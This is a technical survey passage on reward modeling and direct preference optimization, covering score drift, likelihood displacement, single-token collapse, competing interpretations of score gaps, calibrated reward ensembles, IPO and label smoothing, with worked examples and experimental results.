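The chosen response's score falls whenever h_c·h_r is larger than ‖h_c‖², where h_c and h_r are the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. The average of the two scores changes in proportion to ‖h_c‖² − ‖h_r‖², so it rises if the chosen response has the longer vector and falls if the rejected response does.

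The same step also changes the average scores for prompts that weren't in the batch. If a prompt calls for 1,000-word essays, the score of every response to it falls by at least 0.5, while the score of an error-free one-line answer to another prompt hardly changes. No annotator has compared the essays with the one-line answers.

### Scores made from probabilities

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model and trains the policy itself on preference pairs. Its score for a response y to a prompt x is

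score = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The constant β is often 0.1. All scores start at zero, and if training makes a response more probable, its score becomes positive. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss, so the gradients with respect to the scores again sum to zero.

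The level matters more here because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt must add up to one. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start at 40%, and all other responses share the remaining 20%. Training could end in either of these ways:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All others | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
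| Outcome A | 70% | 7% | 23% | 0.56 | −1.74 |
| Outcome B | 20% | 2% | 78% | −0.69 | −3.00 |

The chosen response is ten times as probable as the rejected one in both outcomes, so the loss is the same. But in outcome B the policy mostly generates responses that no annotator has seen. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows a small language model, Pythia-410M, moving toward outcome B under DPO. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall as the separation between them improves.

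Some fall in the average score is unavoidable. Averaged over the responses that the reference model would write, log(π/π_ref) equals minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. The average score therefore starts at zero and can only go down. Chosen responses can still become more probable, because the average covers all responses and others can lose probability. In outcome A, the chosen response gains 30 points although the average log-ratio is −0.45. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that goes too far, concluding from the fall in the average that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less probable.

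A run reported in *ACPO* (2026), which trained a model on images and text, fits this distinction. Under standard DPO, the chosen responses' score rose and then fell to about +2, while the rejected responses' score fell to −25. The average of the two dropped far below zero, but the chosen responses were still more probable than at the start.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study what they call likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls even though training lowers the loss. Explanations in earlier papers included limited model capacity, interference between training examples, and the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

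To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the answer indicated agreement or disagreement. After briefly fine-tuning three models on the preferred answers, they ran DPO with one preferred token and one rejected token. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

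| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
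| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite. Displacement also occurred in models trained without the fine-tuning.

The explanation is similar to the two-feature example. A language model computes each token's probability from a logit, which is the inner product of the model's hidden state and a vector for that token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Anything the two vectors share cancels, and the remainder may line up better with "Yes" than with "No".

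For longer responses, the hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

H_c is the sum of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen response, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected response. This expression determines whether the chosen score falls under a linear layer. In the two-feature example, it equals 2 − 1 = 1, and the chosen score fell.

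The derivation treats hidden states as free parameters and replaces a set of varying coefficients with ones, so it needed testing. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's CHES, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, and in groups with low CHES it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, edit distance between the texts and the inner product of the last hidden states, didn't predict the decreases. In pairs with high CHES, the rejected response was often longer, as in the two-feature example.

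Displacement did the most harm in an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Lowering the probability of one refusal had lowered the probability of refusals in general and raised that of answers that complied.

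Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more than adding the term did. The supervised term makes the loss depend directly on the level of the scores, so the total gradient is no longer zero.

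Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may be harmless in many cases. It is riskier when few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to earlier findings that DPO tends to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, where probability taken from a correct answer can easily go to wrong ones. Displacement also usually persists. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

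### Collapse onto one token

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme failure. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. Their loss extends Bradley-Terry to lists by training the model to pick the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. A response's score is its average log-probability per token, computed without a reference model.

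On 600 unseen lists, the trained model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated "textt", a token to which the original model had assigned an extremely low probability. Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, running some for up to six times as long. Fourteen lineages collapsed, twelve onto a single token and two onto forms of one word, such as "collision" or "crash".

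They trace the collapse to an offset in the hidden states. Training shifts the final hidden state by nearly the same vector at every position and for every prompt, in both chosen and rejected responses. When they added only this vector to the original model's hidden states in the driving experiment, the average log-probability per token fell by 65.1 for chosen responses and 65.2 for rejected ones. The loss depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, so it barely changes. But when the offset passes through the output layer, it raises the logits of some tokens more than others. If it lifts an unlikely token above the original model's first choice, that token can become the most likely one.

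Interventions support this account. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits reduced the share of degenerate texts on 60 prompts from 100% to zero. Supervised fine-tuning without any ranking also produced a shared offset, but that offset did not strongly favor any token. The ranking loss is therefore not the only source of the offset, but it affects the offset's size and direction.

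Li and colleagues propose subtracting the offset from the hidden states before computing the rejected responses' part of the loss, so that enlarging the offset no longer lowers those responses' scores. They also penalize the offset's length, its largest effect on any token, or both. On four base models, this method prevented single-token collapse at up to three times the original training length and kept pairwise accuracy between 0.94 and 0.96. With only a supervised term, Llama-2-7B still put 71% of the displaced probability on one token. At six times the original training length, the method was less reliable, and some models moved probability to punctuation or to families of related words.

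The 99.5% accuracy and the 14 collapses both come from lists of four. Li and colleagues tested ordinary pairs on only a few base models, mostly from the Llama family, and the results depended on the loss. The table shows runs of Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. Its second column gives the gap in average log-probability per token at which the push falls to about 1% of its initial size. SimPO (simple preference optimization) is a variant that averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference model.

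| Loss | Gap per token at which the push fades | Degenerate texts, usual training | Degenerate texts, three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 42 | 99% | 99% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 2.4 | 0.7% | 80% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 1% |

DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so a gap of a given size is spread over about 180 tokens, and the gradient shrinks while the gap per token is still small. The reference model doesn't explain why DPO avoids collapse, since training with the per-token loss collapsed even with a reference model. For pairs, the losses that risk collapse therefore seem to be those that keep widening the gap until it is very large per token. We don't know how often they would cause collapse outside the few models tested.

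Li and colleagues didn't train a separate reward model. In such a model, a shared offset b in the representations would add w·b to every score, where w is the weight vector of the linear layer. The offset would change only the level of the scores, because a reward model has no vocabulary of competing tokens.

### Thresholds and comparisons across prompts

A change in the average level of the scores doesn't affect comparisons within a prompt, but it may change which responses pass a fixed threshold. In the two-feature example, a filter that keeps responses scoring above −0.1 accepts the chosen response after one training step, when its score is −0.05. After three steps the score is −0.14 and the filter discards it, although the model now assigns a higher probability to it being the better response. Developers therefore have to reset any threshold when they retrain a reward model.

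*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration layer for uses such as safety gating, where a system must decide whether to let a single response through. The layer converts a raw score into a probability, for example the probability that the response is acceptable. Fitting it requires labels on individual responses, which comparisons don't supply. If the layer receives only the score, it can correct a shift common to all prompts but not shifts that differ between them. After the single step in the two-feature example, a 1,000-word essay without errors scores −0.50 and a ten-word answer with three errors scores about −0.16, so no threshold keeps the essay and discards the short answer.

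*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value. But accuracy and calibration on pairs can't show whether the average score has drifted.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's filtering experiment suggested that score levels contain some information. Shared weights can carry information about quality from one prompt to another, but the training loss doesn't measure whether that information is accurate. Published measurements of how far levels drift in separate reward models are hard to find. Developers who want to compare scores across prompts need to test them on responses that people have rated one at a time.

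## Two readings of a score: a place in an order, or the log-odds of winning

Some researchers treat a reward model's scores only as a ranking of responses. Others also treat the gap between two scores as the predicted log-odds that a person would pick one response over the other. Both groups can train with the Bradley-Terry loss, but they disagree about whether a model needs fixing if it ranks responses well and gets the gaps wrong.

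### Order consistency

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that a reward model only has to rank responses in the order of their true utility, because developers use it to find good responses. They compare reward models to ordinary neural classifiers, which are overconfident but remain popular because they are accurate.

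Let r be the true utility of a response and r̂ the learned score. The scores are order-consistent if, for any two prompts x₁ and x₂ with responses y₁ and y₂,

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) × (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. The definition is therefore equivalent to r̂ = h(r) for some strictly increasing function h, which may stretch parts of the scale and squeeze others. A model whose gaps are all three times too wide satisfies the definition, just as a calibrated model does. But because x₁ and x₂ may be different prompts, the definition requires a single order over all responses to all prompts. Votes between responses to the same prompt can't establish that order, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the differences between them.

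Nobody observes r, so Sun and colleagues use annotators' votes instead and measure accuracy, which is how often the model's order agrees with those votes. They assume that an annotator picks the truly better response with a probability that rises from one half towards one as the difference in utility grows. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which this curve is a sigmoid. As long as annotators are right more often than wrong on every pair, the true order is the one that agrees with them most often. A flexible enough model with enough data can therefore find the true order by maximizing accuracy, even if the curve isn't a sigmoid.

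Their formal guarantee for imperfect models is much narrower, because it applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of the annotators' votes. In an example from the full 2024 version, Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators would label between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, depending on how reliable they are and how much the responses differ. Even a model that ordered every pair correctly couldn't agree with more of the votes than that, so the guarantee covers none of the cases in the example.

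### Why best-of-n ignores the size of the scores

If f is strictly increasing, the response with the highest score s also has the highest f(s). Best-of-n sampling therefore returns the same response whether it uses s or f(s). Suppose three responses score 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9. Cubing the scores gives 0.03, 1.73 and 6.86. Best-of-n sampling still picks the third response, but the gap between the top two widens from 0.7 to 5.13, which raises the predicted probability that the best beats the second-best from 67% to 99.4%.

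The function can even differ between prompts, because best-of-n never compares responses to different prompts. Best-of-n therefore requires less than order consistency. The same invariance holds whenever a developer uses only the order within a prompt, for example to select the best and worst of ten responses as a new training pair.

The invariance applies to transformations of one model's scores. If a developer changes the loss and trains again, the new scores aren't usually a transformation of the old ones, and best-of-n may pick different responses. A change meant to improve calibration can therefore make the ranking better or worse.

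### Training a classifier on single responses

If only order matters, the loss doesn't have to compare two responses. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair, labeling the chosen response 1 and the rejected one 0, and training an ordinary classifier on the separate responses. The score is the classifier's logit, the log-odds it gives to label 1. With the usual classification loss, this is the pointwise loss from the previous section, −log σ(s) − log σ(−t). They argue that the classifier can order a pair wrongly only if it misclassifies at least one of the two responses, so the chance of a wrong order is at most the sum of the two chances of misclassification.

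The classifier estimates how often a response wins against a random opponent. Suppose votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, response i has the score r_i, and its opponents' scores r_j come from some fixed distribution. Then

P(i wins) = average over j of exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

As a function of exp(r_j), this fraction is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, its average is at least its value at the average of exp(r_j). Taking log-odds gives a lower bound on the classifier's score s_i:

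s_i ≥ r_i − log(average of exp(r_j))

The last term is the same for every response that faces the same opponents. The table shows an invented case in which half the opponents have a Bradley-Terry score of 2 and half have a score of −2.

| Bradley-Terry score | Chance of beating a random opponent | Classifier score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6% | −2.74 | −5.33 |
| −2 | 26% | −1.05 | −3.33 |
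| 0 | 50% | 0 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 94% | 2.74 | 2.67 |

The bound is close for strong responses and loose for weak ones. The two sets of scores have the same order because the formula for P(i wins) increases with r_i for any opponent, though the bound itself doesn't prove this. The gaps between scores do change. A response with a score of 2 beats one with a score of −2 in 98% of votes, but their classifier scores differ by only 2.10, which the sigmoid converts to 89%. The classifier is calibrated for how often a response wins against random opponents, so its gaps aren't the log-odds for a particular pair.

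Most preference data compares responses to the same prompt, so the argument about order holds only within a prompt. The average win rate is 50% for every prompt, however good its responses are, so splitting the pairs gives the classifier no information about which prompts received better responses.

### Experiments with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 runs. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and responses from six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers). They treated the scores from an existing reward model, the "golden" model, as the true utilities. Simulated annotators picked the better of two responses with probability σ(β × difference in utility), where a larger β makes them more reliable.

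The reward models they tested were small three-layer networks on top of frozen embeddings, vectors that represent each prompt and response. For classification they also tried LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Each dataset had about 2,300 test prompts. For each prompt, every reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the golden model rated the pick.

With 40,000 training pairs, the classifiers' picks generally received higher ratings than the Bradley-Terry models' picks. The classifiers also did better with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 pairs. When Sun and colleagues raised β from 0.5 to 10, the share of wrong labels fell from 38% to 5%. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance dropped more as errors became more common.

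The simulated votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the Bradley-Terry loss still often performed worse. Modeling the probabilities correctly therefore gave no reliable advantage in ranking, which supports the order reading. But best-of-500 selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the experiment could not have detected any benefit from calibrated gaps between them. It also used only one default configuration for each method. By contrast, when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained language models directly, pairwise losses beat pointwise ones, so the better loss for ranking seems to depend on the setting.

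In another experiment, the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts. Reward models trained on these comparisons picked better responses than models trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often produced no improvement over the base model. When they paired the best with the worst, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs differed in utility about as little as the middle-ranked ones, so the problem may be common in practice.

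Comparisons across prompts also constrain the levels of the scores, as order consistency requires. The golden model gives every response a number, so it can compare a poem with a recipe as easily as two poems, but human annotators might find such comparisons hard to make consistently.

### The gap as a forecast

The case for reading gaps as log-odds starts from a property of the loss. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected loss only by reporting the true probability. If a share p of people prefer response A and the model predicts q, the expected log loss is

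−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) is the loss of a perfect forecast, which no model can avoid because people disagree. KL(p, q), the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, is zero only if q = p. When 70% of people prefer A, the expected loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 70%, 0.69 for 50%, 0.76 for 90%, and 1.39 for 99%.

Accuracy doesn't have this property, since any forecast above 50% is right 70% of the time. Some other plausible measures encourage exaggeration. One is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which averages 0.58 for a forecast of 70% and 0.70 for a forecast of 100%.

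Because the log loss is strictly proper, the best gap for a pair is the log-odds of p, given enough votes and a model free to fit each pair. On this reading, a developer who keeps only the order discards information from the votes. A pair that splits people 51 to 49 looks the same in a ranking as one that splits them 99 to 1. With calibrated gaps, the developer could collect more votes on the first pair but not on the second.

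Sun and colleagues argue that the log-odds reading is unnecessary, but they also prove a theorem that supports it. The theorem shows that a network trained on fixed embeddings with the Bradley-Terry loss learns the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows, even if each pair has only one vote. The gaps between scores then approach the true differences in utility over most of the embedding space. The theorem requires that the true utility be a smooth function of the embedding, that few preferences be close to unanimous, and that training come close to the lowest possible loss. It also limits the number of nonzero weights so that the network cannot memorize every vote.

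Learned scores approach the log-odds of winning less reliably when preferences are lopsided. Raising a probability from 50% to 51% raises the log-odds by 0.04, but raising it from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

The theorem guarantees little for datasets of realistic size. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, its bound on the error shrinks as n to the power −a/(a + d), where n is the number of comparisons and d is the number of entries in the embedding. The constant a is larger if the utility is smoother and if near-unanimous preferences are rarer. With a = 4 and d = 2,000, the exponent is about −0.002, and halving the bound would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many comparisons. Real networks may learn much faster if preferences depend on only a few features, but the theorem doesn't show that they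 do.

### When the forecast can be right

The log loss recovers the share of people who prefer a response only if the recorded votes reflect that share, and in many datasets they don't. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that dataset builders typically reduce several annotators' votes to a single majority label. If 70% of people prefer a response, a majority of three random annotators picks it 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. The score gap that minimizes the loss rises from 0.85 to 1.29 with three annotators and to 1.64 with five, although nobody's preferences have changed. The model is then calibrated to the majority votes of small groups instead of to individual votes. Repeated passes over single votes have a similar effect.

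The pairs must also resemble those that the model will score later, because minimizing the log loss on one population of pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on another. The earlier reward model, whose only feature was which response is longer, learned that the longer one wins 60% of the time. If a developer trained a policy with it, and the responses became so long that people preferred the longer one only 45% of the time, the model would still score the longer response 0.41 higher and give it a 60% chance of winning.

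Finally, the model must be able to represent the true preference rates. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the best scores are all equal, as in the cycle of three teams. The loss is then 0.69 per vote, while predicting each pair separately could reduce it to 0.61. A network with too few features is also limited, because it must give similar score gaps to pairs it can't distinguish.

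### When annotators disagree by different amounts

A model could satisfy the first two conditions and still have gaps that are easy to misread. Suppose the gap between responses A and B is +4 for half the annotators and −1 for the other half. The first group picks A in 98% of votes and the second in 27%. A gets 62.5% of the pooled vote, so a reward model that predicted votes correctly would have a gap of 0.51, the log-odds of that share. This is about a third of the two groups' average gap of 1.5.

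The difference arises because once someone picks A 98% of the time, a stronger preference can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. The next table adds a third response, C. For each group, C is as far below B as B is below A.

| Pair | First group's gap | Second group's gap | Pooled vote for the first response | Log-odds of pooled vote | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +4 | −1 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 1.5 |
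| B against C | +4 | −1 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| A against C | +8 | −2 | 55.9% | 0.24 | 3.0 |

Both groups feel more strongly about A and C than about either neighboring pair, but the pooled vote between A and C is closer to even. The first group was already almost unanimous on the neighboring pairs, so only the second group's votes change much. Although each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the population as a whole doesn't, so no single set of scores can match all three shares. If the gaps between neighbors are both 0.51, the gap between A and C is 1.03, which predicts 74% instead of 56%.

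A mixed population also makes the order reading ambiguous. If the first group makes up only 30% of annotators, the pooled vote for A over B falls to 48%, so most votes favor B even though the mean gap still favors A by 0.5. Sun and colleagues assume a single true utility that annotators perceive with errors, so they leave open which of these orders a reward model should be consistent with.

The mean gap isn't necessarily a better target. A gap of 4 means a group votes the same way 98% of the time. The group may care a great deal about the difference, or care little but find it easy to see. Averaging the gaps treats a unit of consistency in one group as equal to a unit in the other, and votes alone can't justify that.

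### Matching vote shares with several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues avoid compressing such disagreements into one score. They train an ensemble, a set of k reward functions with weights α₁ to α_k that sum to one. For each pair of responses, every function votes for the response it scores higher. The predicted share p̂ is the total weight of the functions that vote for the first response, and p* is the share of the population that prefers it. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

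average over prompts and pairs of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

This definition is stricter than the pairwise calibration defined earlier because p̂ has to be close to the share for each pair. Under the earlier definition, a model that gave every favored response a 70% chance of winning could pass if 70% of them won. The stricter definition combines the two readings of a score, since each function's vote depends only on the order of its scores, while the ensemble as a whole forecasts a probability.

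An ensemble with one function for every annotator would be perfectly calibrated but enormous. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small one can come close. They draw k annotators at random and give each one's reward function equal weight. For any pair, the share of the k who prefer the first response averages p*, with a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all pairs is therefore at most 1/(4k) in expectation, so at least one such ensemble has an error within that bound. With 25 functions the bound is 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. With eight it is 0.031, or about 18 points.

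The proof shows that a good small ensemble exists but not how to find it, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every vote share known, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in general unless P = NP. Another theorem shows that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary, with some loss of calibration. But the threshold for removal is so high that it excludes few functions unless annotators mostly agree and the ensemble is already very well calibrated.

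Different populations of annotators can also produce the same vote shares. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it does when people are divided equally among all six possible rankings. But nobody ranks B first in the first population, while a third of people do in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't distinguish such cases, so a perfectly calibrated ensemble may still mispredict which response people would choose from three or more.

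In practice they build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns from soft labels with a squared-error loss. Each later model learns from the error the current ensemble leaves, and the program then readjusts all the weights. During training, the sigmoid of the gap replaces the all-or-nothing vote, which has no useful gradient because it jumps from zero to one.

The experiments used ensembles of eight Llama-3-8B models, trained on four datasets with several votes per pair. In one of them, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are ten other reward models. The majority share is the fraction of annotators who agreed with the majority on a pair, averaged over pairs.

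| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

Halpern and colleagues compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward function whose vote on each pair is all-or-nothing. Such a function always picks the majority's response, and its squared error on a pair is (1 − p)², where p is the majority share. On held-out prompts from all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models already had lower error than this function. The improvement leveled off at about six models.

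This standard is easy to beat on some of the datasets. A forecast of 50% for every pair has a squared error of (p − 0.5)². Subtracting the best all-or-nothing function's error, (1 − p)², leaves p − 0.75, so the constant forecast has the lower error on any dataset whose average majority share is below 75%. The averages in the table put MultiPref below that threshold, and HelpSteer2 narrowly below it. Two reward functions with opposite preferences and equal weights would produce this forecast without having learned anything. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are stronger evidence, because a constant 50% forecast would not beat the standard on those datasets.

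The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative under the log-odds reading, a single model whose score gaps the sigmoid converts into probabilities. Such a model can predict 62.5% for a pair without an ensemble. It has trouble only when no single set of scores can reproduce the shares for all the pairs, as with A, B and C above, and the experiments don't show how often that happens in real data.

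Halpern and colleagues also want several functions because each can train its own policy, which lets a system offer several viewpoints or sample from them in proportion to their weights. To check that the functions differed, they had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were clearly distinct, though less so for Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset. Halpern and colleagues ignore the size of each function's scores partly for mathematical convenience, and note that this simplification is most accurate when the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference model is weak.

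### Where the readings part

The two readings lead to different expectations about reward models trained in the usual way, on hard labels with one vote per pair. If score gaps are read as log-odds, people should split about 70 to 30 on a pair with a gap of 0.85, and whether they do has to be measured. A developer who needs only the order can accept a poor match, as long as her use of the scores doesn't depend on their size. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order, but it is less clear whether reinforcement learning does.

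## The view that the objective inflates scores and needs restraint

If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, a single annotator picks A four times out of five, and three annotators all pick A about half the time. In those cases the recorded share for A is 100%, and a model that can assign any scores can always lower the Bradley-Terry loss by widening the gap between them. Some researchers consider this a flaw in the objective. They argue that hard labels reward confidence the data don't support, so the loss should stop rewarding a wider gap at some point. Some of their remedies limit the gap and others fix the overall level of the scores. At least one seems to work for a different reason than its inventors gave.

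### Preferences that look certain

Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy π close to a reference model. Training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence of π from π_ref

and the best policy for this objective is

π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(score / β)

The odds between two responses are therefore their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(gap/β). A large β should keep the policy near the reference model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this fails when preferences look certain. If the gap is infinite, the rejected response gets a probability of zero for every β. With finite gaps the penalty still works, but it weakens as the recorded preferences approach unanimity.

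Azar and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to DPO than to separate reward models. They observe that reward models usually underfit hard labels, partly because developers regularize them, so the scores stay finite and the policy stays closer to the reference model. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. They add that stopping training early can also limit overfitting.

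Azar and colleagues' own remedy starts from a more general objective that rewards a response by Ψ(P), where P is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. But log-odds rise steeply as P approaches 1 and have no upper limit. They instead set Ψ(P) = P, so that the reward is the win rate, which can't exceed 1. They call the result identity preference optimization (IPO).

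Like DPO, IPO trains the policy directly on pairs. Let h be the chosen response's log(π/π_ref) minus the rejected response's. Then

IPO loss = average over pairs of (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss is zero when h reaches 1/(2β) and rises again if h goes further. (Azar and colleagues write τ for the constant called β here.) DPO multiplies log-ratios by β to get its scores, so in those units the target gap is 0.5 for every β.

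When a free pair has several votes, the total squared error is smallest when the gap between the two scores equals the share of votes for A minus one half. The table compares this with the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Share who prefer A | Gap under the Bradley-Terry loss | Gap under IPO, in the same units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
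| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

A developer can still recover the vote share from an IPO gap by adding 0.5 to it, but not by applying the sigmoid. If every pair has one vote, IPO pulls all the gaps toward 0.5. This removes the false certainty but adds no information about how strong each preference is.

The squared loss also removes the problem with separable data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) considers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a constant for each prompt. For these policies, minimizing the IPO loss is ordinary linear regression with the same target, 1/(2β), for every pair. The solution is finite and has a closed form, provided that the feature differences between responses span the feature space.

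The original evidence for IPO comes from very small problems. In the simplest, two responses each start with a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers the first. DPO ends with the first at 100% for every β. IPO ends with it at 99.3% when β = 0.1, 62% when β = 1 and 51% when β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves. In another problem, Azar and colleagues recorded one vote for each pair of three responses, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. They trained for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated each run ten times. DPO always converged to producing only A, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

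IPO restrains only the gap in log-ratios. That gap is the same for outcomes A and B in the earlier DPO example, where the chosen response ended at 70% or at 20%, so their IPO loss is also the same. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) makes this a formal objection. If the data compare only two of three possible responses, IPO fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but leaves open how much probability the policy gives the third. If the reference model almost never writes the third response, the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the IPO loss is at its minimum. Azar and colleagues note the same freedom in an appendix, and their proof that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce.

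### Softening the labels

Label smoothing keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but changes the labels. For a smoothing rate ε, the loss on a pair with gap d is

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

which is the loss for a soft label of 1 − ε. The push on the gap is 1 − ε − σ(d), so it reaches zero at

d = log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 10%, the gap is log 9, or 2.20. Some software spreads the smoothing over both outcomes, so a setting of 10% gives a label of 95% and a gap of 2.94. Label smoothing limits the gap between two scores but does not constrain their overall level.

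Smoothing stops the score gap at the same value for every pair with unanimous votes, however many people voted. It also distorts gaps that were already correct. If 75 of 100 annotators pick A, 10% smoothing turns the share into 70%, and the gap settles at 0.85 instead of 1.10. The right amount of smoothing would depend on how often annotators disagree. That rate varies between pairs, and a dataset with one vote per pair doesn't record it.

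Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This doesn't limit the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's, because the loss on a hard label still falls as the gap widens. The assumption mainly affects pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label. At a gap of −5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.99 under the ordinary loss but only 0.11 under theirs. A few labels that strongly contradict the rest therefore have much less effect on the model's weights.

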